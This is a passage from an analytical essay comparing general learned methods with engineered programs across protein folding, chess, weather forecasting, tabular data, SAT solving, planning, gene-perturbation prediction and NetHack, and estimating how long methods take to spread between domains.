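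In this design, the distance network did not learn from errors in the final structure. AlphaFold 2, in 2020, replaced the separate optimisation with layers that output the position of every atom, so DeepMind could train the whole network on those errors. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

| Contest | Best team's median GDT on the hardest targets | Gain |
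|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 40 | |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | about 59 | 19 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 | 28 |

The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated in 2018 that AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one, which put it two years ahead of the trend. His estimate implies a normal gain of about 9.5 points per contest. At that rate, AlphaFold 2's 28-point gain would have taken almost six years, so it moved the record another four years ahead. Someone who saw only the 2016 and 2020 results would have measured a single jump to six years ahead of the trend. If the trend includes AlphaFold's own gain, AlphaFold 2 was only about one year early.

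These figures depend on treating the fast progress just before 2018 as normal. The best team's median fluctuated between roughly 30 and 40 from 2006 to 2016, and both jumps would be far larger if measured against the trend for that whole decade.

### Chess

In August 2020, the free chess program Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions but kept its alpha–beta search. Its old evaluation function calculated a position's value from chess concepts that experts had written and tuned by hand. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the neural evaluation came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

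The network had to be fast because Stockfish gains much of its strength from examining tens of millions of positions per second. AlphaZero, with a much larger network, examined about 60,000. NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) saves work by reusing most of the previous calculation. Each piece on each square contributes a list of numbers to the first layer, which adds the lists up. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for a knight on g1 and adds the one for f3, instead of adding up the whole board again. An ordinary processor can do the work.

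The developers trained the network on millions of positions that Stockfish had scored by searching several moves ahead with its hand-written evaluation. The network, which replaced that evaluation, learned to estimate immediately what the old program could find only by searching.

In a test of 60,000 fast games, the new version scored 63% against the old one, a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games using eight processor threads, it led by 89. The next full release, Stockfish 12, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. Part of that gain came from tuning the rest of the program. Stockfish 11 had gained about 50 points in fourteen months. At that pace, 130 points would have taken about three years, but Stockfish 12 gained them in less than eight months. Computer chess as a whole had less to catch up on, since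 Leela Chess Zero, a neural program modelled on AlphaZero, had already beaten Stockfish in a championship final in 2019.

In the 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested waiting for another data point after people had refined the networks. According to *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, a page on the chess site Lichess, the old evaluation was eventually about 250 points weaker than the networks, so the later networks added about 160 points to the original lead over roughly three years. This is only slightly faster than the whole program had been improving before 2020.

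Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluation for almost three years, in case it could help improve the network or the search. It didn't, and they removed it in July 2023. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reproduces their explanation that it made up about a quarter of the code and no longer mattered for the program's strength. The first full release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024. By 2026, the developers could train Stockfish 18's network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, but the program still used alpha–beta search.

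### Weather forecasting

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity all over the globe. No instrument measures all of this, so forecasting centres combine observations with a recent forecast, in a process called data assimilation. For a single temperature, the calculation is

estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance)

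Suppose the forecast is 20°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1°C shows 17°C. K is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the estimate is 17.6°C. The real procedure does this for millions of linked quantities at once and uses a physical model to keep them consistent. Traditional programs then calculate the coming weather from the equations of atmospheric motion.

Most learned models replace only this last step. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the process to forecast up to ten days ahead. DeepMind trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by data assimilation. Physics-based systems therefore supply both the starting point and the training data. In Jacobs's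 *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, an official at the American weather agency NOAA attributes much of the new models' skill to training on such data.

Learned weather models have very good average scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and it shows how uncertain the outcome is.

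Traditional forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade. NOAA says its learned models may add 18 to 24 hours, or about 7.5 to 10 years of progress at that rate. But NOAA is comparing them with its own older models, and ECMWF's physics-based forecasts are generally better than NOAA's. NOAA built its new models on GraphCast, which was trained on ECMWF data, so part of the gain may come from that data.

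#### Record-breaking weather

A model that learns from past weather might fail on unprecedented weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in an August 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), compares the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on cases where the weather at a given place and time broke the record for 1979–2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 such cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

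HRES had smaller errors than the learned models on all three kinds of record at nearly all forecast ranges, although they mostly did better on ordinary days. The learned models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

The comparison mainly uses cases where a record occurred, which favours a model that predicts records too often. Zhang's team therefore also tested cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. The learned models also forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which can make them miss records. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The learned model forecasts the average, 39°C, and so never predicts a record. A physics-based model that picks one of the two outcomes at random predicts a record half the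 time.

Averaging can explain why the learned models predict too few records, but it doesn't explain their larger errors. In this example, the average is always 3°C off on record days, while the random pick is either exactly right or 6°C off, with a root mean square error of 4.2°C. HRES must therefore either contain better information about these days or lean towards extremes.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation. On forecasts for 2022, the learned models' errors on extremes were mostly misses, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. HRES tended to score better when only actual records counted, and the learned models generally scored better when false alarms were also penalised. One of the scores that does this isn't neutral either, since it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily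 as a similar miss. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring it. After correction, a version of GraphCast that starts from ECMWF's operational data generally beat HRES on monthly records, while Pangu-Weather beat it mainly for wind and low pressure.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based one on heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 21% and 24% better at predicting whether a record would occur. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ones. A standard statistical correction reduced that share to between 9% and 16%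 for the physics-based ensemble, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

The 2025 result covers learned models that give a single forecast, and it probably doesn't extend to learned ensembles, at least for heat. Wessel's team did not test cold or wind. Learned models also tend to predict the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models but underestimate their intensity, according to Messori and colleagues. Their review describes a learned model that predicted the strongest cyclones poorly when its training data contained no strong ones. However, GraphCast predicted the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was about twice the regional maximum in its training data, perhaps because that data included similar storms elsewhere.

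#### What forecasting centres run in 2026

ECMWF has run its own learned model, AIFS, since February 2025 and an ensemble version since July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble improves some forecasts, including surface temperature, by up to 20%. It runs over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy, but its grid is coarser, at 31 km instead of 9 km. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both systems on the same day. *ECMWF's Newsletter No 187 Spring 2026* states that the aim is to combine the two approaches, not to replace physical modelling.

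NOAA put its first learned global model into operation in December 2025. A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources that the physics-based model needs. NOAA also runs an ensemble of learned and physics-based forecasts, and its *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes this ensemble as consistently better than either kind alone.

### When the frame survives

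Most of the engineered frames that disappeared relied on approximations that a network could improve on. A hidden Markov model assumes that each slice of sound depends only on the current state, but people pronounce a vowel differently depending on the sounds around it. AlphaFold's separate optimisation also used an approximate penalty. With enough data, networks learned to work without either the hidden Markov model or the separate optimisation.

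Exact rules and search are harder to replace with learned parts. A chess program can generate every legal move without error using very little computation, and searching ahead lets it check the network's evaluations. In 2024, DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to choose moves without search, using 10 million games annotated by Stockfish. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, about grandmaster level, but Stockfish is far stronger. In poker, DeepStack also kept CFR around its network, because CFR limits how much an opponent can exploit the program.

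Designers can also keep part of an engineered program because it takes little computation. AlphaFold 2 can finish with a short physical simulation that removes overlaps between atoms. This hardly changes the accuracy, but it corrects errors that the network doesn't fully rule out. AlphaFold 2 and, in 2024, AlphaFold 3 also continued to search databases for related proteins.

Data assimilation is a less certain case, because its estimates are not exact and it takes a lot of computing. ECMWF is testing whether a network can forecast without it. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, that is trained only on observations and needs neither ERA5 nor a physics-based starting state. Its input is the last 30 hours of measurements from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources, and it can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest measurements. In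 November 2026, it used only some of the available observations, and ECMWF's operational learned models still started from the physics-based estimate.

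## Where general methods arrived and did not win

General methods have also been tried in fields where they did worse than an elaborate engineered program or a simple average. In a few of these fields they have since taken the lead, so the date of each comparison matters.

### Tables of data

Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and columns such as age and income. The usual task is to predict one column from the others. For years the standard tool was gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a row ("Is income above 30,000?") that leads to a number. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors that remain. If the trees so far predict a house price of 200,000 and the true price is 230,000, the next tree is trained to predict the missing 30,000. Boosted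 trees learn from examples and work in many fields, but their design suits tables particularly well.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree methods with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets. They used at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison and tried about 400 combinations of settings per method on each dataset. The tree methods performed better at every tuning budget and trained faster.

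To find out why, Grinsztajn's team altered the data. When they smoothed out irregularities in the values to be predicted, the trees' accuracy fell markedly but the networks' hardly changed, which suggests that the networks had not learned those irregularities. Useless columns also hurt ordinary networks more than trees. In another test, the team replaced the columns with random mixtures of them, and the networks then did better than the trees. Trees use one column at a time, which helps when each column means something on its own, as real columns usually do, but not when every column is part income and part age.

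TabPFN, a transformer that researchers in Freiburg introduced in 2022, changed the result. Its developers generate huge numbers of artificial tables from random rules, hide some of the values, and train the network to predict them from the other rows. Given a real table, it predicts the missing values without further training. The first version could handle 1,000 rows, and the version released in May 2026 can handle a million.

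*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 small and medium-sized datasets, found that deep networks and pretrained models performed about as well as boosted trees or better. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026, the top ten on TabArena were all pretrained models or automated systems that tune and combine many methods. Prior Labs develops TabPFN, but pretrained models have also done well in independent tests. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the previous version, TabPFN-3, beat the boosted-tree program CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults and on 6 of 7 about the size of the losses.

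*Beyond IID* (2026) found that openly available pretrained models did well on tables with up to 100,000 training rows but lost to tuned conventional methods on larger ones. They also lost on grouped data, where a program has to make predictions for a group, such as a hospital, that is absent from the training rows. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that the boosted-tree program XGBoost outscored TabPFN-3 on two databases of intensive-care patients, by 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other.

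Prior Labs says TabPFN-3.5 narrows these gaps but still trails on large, grouped and time-ordered tables. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks, not trees, lead on those tables. The 2022 result therefore no longer holds for small and medium-sized tables, and whether it holds for large ones depends on the dataset.

### Forecasting sales and other series

Forecasters who want to extend a series of past values, such as monthly sales, have long used exponential smoothing. The program keeps an estimate of the current level and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

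new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

With α = 0.3, an old level of 100 and a latest value of 120, the new level is 106. Extensions of the method add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

The M4 forecasting competition of 2018 compared machine learning with statistical methods on 100,000 time series. Six entries used only machine learning, and all six had larger errors than a plain average of three smoothing methods. Only one of them beat a forecast that repeats the last value with a seasonal adjustment. The winning entry, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, and its error was almost 10% lower than the plain average's.

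In the M5 competition two years later, entrants forecast Walmart sales, and machine learning won. The best entry combined several boosted-tree models and beat the best statistical benchmark by more than 20%. But M5's 42,840 series were closely related and came with prices and holidays, so one model could learn from all of them at once, while M4's series were mostly unrelated and many were short.

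Since 2024 Amazon, Google and others have released networks pretrained on large collections of time series that can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. These networks ranked above the classical statistical methods in the first results of fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks from 2025. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tables, beat the company's earlier specialised forecaster on fev-bench without any additional training on time series. M4's conclusion about machine learning therefore no longer holds, although a pretrained network may sometimes have been trained on series much like the ones in the test.

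### Satisfiability, integer programming and routing

In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, a program has to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. For example, the conditions "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B or C" all hold when B and C are true. Adding "not B or not C" makes the list impossible to satisfy, because the first two conditions require B to be true, and C would then have to be both true and false. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, and these problems can have millions of variables.

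Most modern solvers guess a value for one variable and work out what follows. When they reach a contradiction, they identify the guesses that caused it, add a condition that rules out that combination, and backtrack. If no solution exists, the added conditions amount to a proof, which a separate program can check.

NeuroSAT, a 2018 network that learned to solve small random problems of up to 40 variables, was far from competitive with these solvers, as its developers acknowledged. A network that only predicts that a problem has no solution also gives an engineer no proof that none exists.

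Learned methods for routing came closer. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. On its first attempt, a 2019 network by Wouter Kool and colleagues produced tours of 100 cities that were 4.5% longer than the shortest possible. When it kept the best of 1,280 attempts, they were 2.3% longer. A 2020 successor reduced the excess to 0.14%. But the engineered program Concorde finds the shortest tour for problems of this size and proves that it is the shortest. In 2006 it did the same for 85,900 points.

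Mixed-integer programming means minimising a cost when some quantities, such as the number of lorries, have to be whole numbers. DeepMind's 2020 system kept the exact search of an existing solver, SCIP, and used neural networks to suggest partial solutions and decide how to split the problem. It improved on SCIP, but commercial solvers are generally much faster than SCIP.

#### Language models as solver engineers

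Language models have recently had more success rewriting SAT solvers than networks had replacing them. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, started from five human-written solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one language model planned a change and another edited the code. The researchers' software then checked the new solver's answers and proofs and measured its speed on the 2024 problems. After 70 cycles, the researchers ran the best versions on the 2025 competition's problems, which had not been used in the process.

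| Solver | Problems solved in Yu and colleagues' run |
|---|---|
| Three best evolved versions | 347, 345 and 344 |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 334 |
| Second place in 2025 | 331 |

The evolved solvers' lead of 13 problems is much bigger than the winner's lead of three over second place. However, the evolved solvers were not competition entries, and the winner had solved 327 problems on the official computers. The language models also needed human guidance. Without initial rules about planning, coding and checking, they made unstable changes and the solvers did not keep improving.

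The result here also depends on which solver is used for comparison. In a project called AutoSAT, Yiwen Sun and colleagues used language models to rewrite parts of a solver. Their solver beat MiniSat, a classic program from the 2000s, on 12 of 19 collections of problems, but beat the modern solver Kissat on only four.

In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent write a solver for a related kind of logic problem from scratch. The solver was competitive on standard tests, but the agent could not make it produce complete proofs for every impossible problem.

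The SAT Competition puts solvers that AI has written or tuned in separate categories and excludes them from the regular prizes, according to its *Competition Tracks* page. The 2026 main-track winner solved 276 problems, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by a group that develops solvers. It combined Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetries in a problem. Since AI-written solvers were excluded from the regular prizes, this win doesn't show that they would have lost. Solvers written by people and by AI both still use the engineered search method.

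### Planning

A planning program receives a starting state, a goal and a list of allowed actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For example, it might have to deliver packages with several trucks. Early language models failed even at simple versions of these tasks.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains. Some of the problems had solutions of more than 1,000 steps. An independent program checked every plan. Three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 planning competition, had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. A 2026 revision of the paper includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

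| Domain (45 problems each) | Best classical planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | 31 | 44 |
| Spanner | 38 | 45 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 |
| Rovers | 34 | 16 |

Gemini solved 245 problems in total, and the best single planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. But the best planner differs by domain. Running all three planners side by side would have solved at least 253 problems, the sum of the middle column, and would still have used far less compute than a large language model.

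Corrêa's team also replaced all names with random strings, so that words like "truck" and "drive" no longer provided clues. Gemini's total fell to 231, while the classical planners' results did not change because they don't use the meanings of words. Gemini still often identified the underlying puzzle in four of the eight domains, so familiarity may have helped there, but its total fell by only seven in the other four.

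Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The comparison leaves out the reasoning models o1 and o3, so the jump may look more sudden than it was. The field's record rose only from 234 to 245. Classical planners also keep a clear lead at finding the shortest possible plan, because this requires proving that no shorter one exists.

### Predicting what a gene change does

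Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene in a cell and measure how thousands of other genes respond. These perturbation experiments are expensive, so several groups have pretrained large networks on data from millions of single cells, hoping to predict the results.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep models. One test used data on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes whose activity experimenters had increased. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. Their simplest serious rival just added up the separate effects:

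prediction for A and B together = level with A raised + level with B raised − normal level

The levels are logarithms. If another gene's level is normally 5, but 6 with A and 7 with B, the additive rule predicts 8 with A and B together. The rule used no data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

The additive rule cannot predict interactions, where two genes together have an effect that their separate effects don't suggest. None of the deep networks found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from a normal cell, even though they should have an advantage here.

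For genes whose perturbations were not in the training data, no deep model consistently beat predicting the average response to the other perturbations. Only a simple linear model that used perturbation data from a different cell type consistently beat all the other approaches. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells helped very little.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but they asked the deep models' developers to review their code, which makes a simple mistake in running the models less likely. Wong, Hill and Moccia, at the drug company Pfizer, came to a similar conclusion in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). *Systema* also found that averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets.

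A public contest gave more mixed results. The Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes more than 300 final entries, which had to predict how a type of stem cell responds to perturbations. Many entries improved at telling perturbations apart and identifying the genes that respond, but almost all had a larger average error than a naive baseline. The winning team combined a pretrained network with simple statistics such as each gene's average activity.

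By contrast, *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that its network beat the best existing methods in every setting it tested. The rivals listed in the journal version include other deep models, boosted trees and a no-change prediction, but not a prediction of the average response.

*VCBench* (2026) concludes that the winner depends on the setting and the measure, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* leaves the question open. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (November 2026) found that a linear model could still nearly match one network's full prediction stage when given the same inputs. The second contest, announced in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), is a harder test because entrants must predict responses in cell types for which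 they receive no perturbation data.

### Weak baselines

Some earlier papers had reported that deep models were good at predicting the effects of perturbations. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that these papers often compared the models with weak baselines. One paper compared its network with a linear model that apparently predicted no change for any new perturbation.

Comparisons with weak standard methods are common in machine-learning research on fluid flow. Engineers normally calculate flows by dividing space into a grid and solving the equations of motion step by step, and a trained network can often produce an answer much faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed such an improvement over a standard method. Of these, 60 (79%) made the comparison with a weak one.

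A fair comparison requires an efficient solver and equal accuracy. Suppose a network is 100 times faster than a solver on a fine grid, but only as accurate as the same solver on a grid four times coarser. In a two-dimensional flow, the coarser grid has a sixteenth as many points and usually allows time steps four times as long, so the solver runs 64 times faster. At equal accuracy, the network is then only about 1.6 times faster than the solver (100 / 64).

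McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers often leave out problems on which their networks did badly, and that negative results tend to go unpublished. Networks can still beat physical solvers. Learned weather models have outperformed the best operational forecasts on many measures.

Testing on few datasets can have a similar effect. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that some deep-learning methods for tabular data lose their advantage as researchers add datasets. Conversely, a study that tests an old or badly tuned network can make an engineered program look unbeatable. Early findings that language models could not plan became outdated within about two years.

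### NetHack

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which a character explores a randomly generated dungeon. A game can take tens of thousands of moves, and a player whose character dies must start over. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that in a 2021 contest between hand-written programs and neural networks, the best hand-written programs had a median score more than four times that of the best networks.

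*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) attributes the hand-written programs' win largely to long-term strategy. Programmers could include routines such as finding a particular town, and decide when to use each one. The neural networks had to discover such strategies by trial and error, with rare rewards.

Piterbarg and colleagues then recorded the winning program's games and trained networks to imitate it. Their best network improved on earlier ones by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it could also practise. It still trailed the program it was imitating, and the team found that larger networks alone would not close the gap.

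Researchers now mostly test language models on the game. A high score doesn't always mean real progress, so they often use a measure described in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026). It converts the dungeon level and experience a player has reached into the chance that a human player would win from there. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that coding agents play significantly better when they can search a log of everything that has happened so far. It compares them with other language-model agents, so it doesn't show whether they would beat the 2021 winner.

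### What the losses have in common

The type of training data seems to matter more than the amount. A shortage of data could explain the results on gene perturbations, where a model might have only a hundred or so examples, but TabPFN does best on small tables and worst on large ones. Networks for SAT and fluid flow often lost even though their developers can generate as many training examples as their computing budget allows. TabPFN's artificial tables resemble its real task, whereas measurements of undisturbed cells don't show what happens when someone changes a gene.

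The need for exact answers helps explain why engineered programs still dominate SAT and optimal planning. These tasks can require proof that no solution or no shorter plan exists, which is much harder for a method that only proposes answers. Ordinary plans must also be exactly right, since one illegal move makes a plan useless, but a program can easily check them and discard the wrong ones. Gemini solved more of these ordinary planning problems than any single planner. Exactness cannot explain the losses on tables or genes, where approximate predictions are enough.

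Decades of work on an engineered program don't reliably keep it from being replaced either. SAT solvers had decades of work behind them and were not replaced, but neural networks did replace Go programs and chess evaluation functions with similar histories. The additive rule for genes took almost no work and still beat seven deep models.

Rivals that need little computation mainly slow the adoption of general methods. A company that can plan its deliveries in seconds on one processor has little reason to pay for a language model, even one that solves a few more problems. In contests with a time limit, such as the SAT Competition, speed also affects the score. But boosted trees were overtaken on small tables even though they run quickly, and they are slower than they look once tuning is included. Results in *TabPFN-3* (2026) show that tuning CatBoost took about 250 times as long as using its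 default settings, for a gain of 39 Elo points, while TabPFN works without tuning.

In most of these cases, the competing method had built-in knowledge that the general method had to learn. Trees treat each column separately, the additive rule is based on the assumption that effects add up, and the NetHack programs contained whole strategies. Hand-designed image features also contained useful knowledge, but neural networks overtook them once trained on enough suitable images. Built-in knowledge therefore better explains a delay than a permanent defeat.

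### "Never" and "not yet"

Only a proof that the rival's result is the best possible can rule out a future win for a general method. No network will find a shorter tour than one that Concorde has proved optimal, although it might find the same tour faster. Noise can also set a limit. The Arc Institute warns that random variation between cells may make it very hard to reduce the average error much below that of a naive baseline, however accurately a model represents the biology.

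Elsewhere, it is safer to say that general methods have not won yet, but that is a weak claim unless they are gaining on the methods they compete with. Language models were clearly gaining in planning, as was TabPFN on tabular data. For gene perturbations, there is no similarly clear trend against the simple baselines, and for NetHack nobody seems to have run the comparison that would show one.

When language models did take the lead in planning, they improved only slightly on the previous best result. This fits the model of delay, since researchers had been testing them on planning for years.

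## How long a method takes to spread between domains

Researchers tested language models on planning problems for years before one took the lead, so that field was waiting for better models. In other fields, nobody had tried the general method at all. To tell these cases apart, we can split the time a method takes to spread into three delays:

- *Trial delay* runs from the method's first clear success to its first trial in the new domain.
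- *Record delay* runs from that trial to the first record.
- *Adoption delay* runs from the record until most people in the domain use the method.

A catch-up jump can grow only during the trial and record delays, because the record has already moved by the time adoption begins. The adoption delay affects how fast the field improves afterwards.

### Choosing a starting date

LeCun and his colleagues published a convolutional network that read handwritten postcodes in 1989. Their longer 1998 paper, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described the design that AlexNet later enlarged. The time the method took to reach other domains depends heavily on which success we count as the first:

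| Starting date | Years to R-CNN's detection record (2013) | Years to AlphaGo (2015) | Years to Kooi's mammography network (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 (postcodes) | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| 1998 (fuller design) | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The delay that determines the size of a jump starts when the method could first have matched the record in the new domain. That date differs between domains, and we can usually only guess it. Counting from 1989 includes many years in which no computer could have trained a large enough network, while counting from 2012 shows how quickly people reacted to a public success but leaves out any earlier neglect.

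### Three methods and their dates

The table below dates each method from its first widely noticed success. For convolutional networks that is AlexNet, although Berkman Sahiner and colleagues had published results with smaller ones on mammograms in 1996, and Sutskever and Vinod Nair had published a paper on using them for Go in 2008. In November 2012, weeks after AlexNet's win, Dan Cireşan and colleagues used a network to win a contest for finding dividing cells on slides of breast tissue.

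Monte Carlo tree search began with Coulom's 2006 paper on Crazy Stone. Kocsis and Szepesvári's UCT paper of the same year was already partly about planning, and included a test on steering a sailing boat in changing wind. In 2007, Hilmar Finnsson and Yngvi Björnsson's CadiaPlayer used UCT to win the yearly contest in general game playing, where programs get the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before playing it. Thomas Keller and Patrick Eyerich's PROST, also based on UCT, won a 2011 contest in planning under uncertainty. By 2010, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, people had also applied Monte Carlo tree search to bus regulation, paraphrasing and biometric security.

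Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer for translation in June 2017. Niki Parmar and colleagues used one to generate images in February 2018. In October 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues' Vision Transformer narrowly beat the best convolutional networks on ImageNet. Alexander Rives and colleagues trained a transformer on protein sequences in 2019. In weather forecasting, Casper Sønderby and colleagues' MetNet used self-attention in 2020 to predict rain a few hours ahead. Kaifeng Bi and colleagues reported in November 2022 that their transformer, Pangu-Weather, had smaller errors than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES).

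| Method | New domain | First trial | First record or contest win | Trial delay (years) | Record delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks (October 2012) | Object detection | R-CNN, November 2013 | R-CNN, November 2013 | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Go | By 2008 (Sutskever and Nair's network) | AlphaGo, October 2015 | none (tried before 2012) | at least 7 |
| | Breast tissue slides | Cireşan's network, November 2012 | Cireşan's network, November 2012 | 0.1 | 0 |
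| | Mammograms | Sahiner's network, 1996 | Kooi's network, August 2016 | none (tried before 2012) | 20 |
| Tree search (mid-2006) | General game playing | CadiaPlayer, 2007 | CadiaPlayer, 2007 | about 1 | 0 |
| | Planning | Sailing test, 2006 | PROST, 2011 | about 0 | about 5 |
| Transformers (June 2017) | Language understanding | GPT, June 2018 | BERT, October 2018 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| | Images | Parmar's generator, February 2018 | Vision Transformer, October 2020 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
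| | Proteins | Rives's model, April 2019 | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| | Weather | MetNet, March 2020 | Pangu-Weather, November 2022 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Most of the trial delays are under three years, but the table contains only transfers that eventually worked. It leaves out domains where people gave up on a method or haven't tried it yet, so typical delays are probably longer. The dates also depend on how broadly we define a domain. Parmar's network set a record in image generation, so the record delay for images would be zero if any image task counted.

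Adoption delays vary even more. Nearly every ImageNet team had switched to convolutional networks within two years of AlexNet, and every competitive poker program used CFR within about six years of the 2007 paper. Contestants can switch as soon as a method wins, but hospitals and weather services first have to check that a new program is safe and reliable. ECMWF still runs its physics-based model alongside the learned one.

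### What sets the delay

The availability of data explains much of the difference between the two medical rows. The organisers of the tissue contest had already marked the dividing cells for every team, whereas Kooi's team needed about 45,000 mammograms. The Vision Transformer beat convolutional networks only after training on about 300 million labelled photographs from a private Google collection. When Dosovitskiy's team trained it on ImageNet alone, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size.

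Slow hardware held back neural networks in general and favoured their rivals. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) notes that kernel machines, which include support vector machines, did about as well in various applications with far less computation.

Some domains also need an adapted version of the method. General game playing needed little adaptation, because tree search can start from the rules alone, without an evaluation function, which nobody can write for a game they haven't seen. Predicting protein structures needed much more, so DeepMind designed new attention layers for AlphaFold 2 that compare related proteins and track the relation between each pair of amino acids.

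A field's habits can delay its adoption of a method that already works. In February 2012, Clément Farabet, LeCun and two colleagues posted a paper about a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a scene. They reported record accuracy on two standard datasets, and the network was about ten times faster than competing methods. CVPR, a major computer vision conference, rejected the paper, and LeCun complained publicly about the reviews. A machine-learning conference accepted it. That autumn, AlexNet, another convolutional network, won the ImageNet contest.

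Citations suggest that the neglect was general, which one rejection can't show. Bianchini and colleagues took the five references that neural-network papers cited most in each year from 2000 to 2018, and grouped the 18 works by when people cited them. LeCun's 1998 paper and AlexNet are both in the group that became influential in the later years. In the earlier years, researchers mostly cited theoretical work. Some of this neglect was reasonable, given how well kernel machines performed on the computers of the time.

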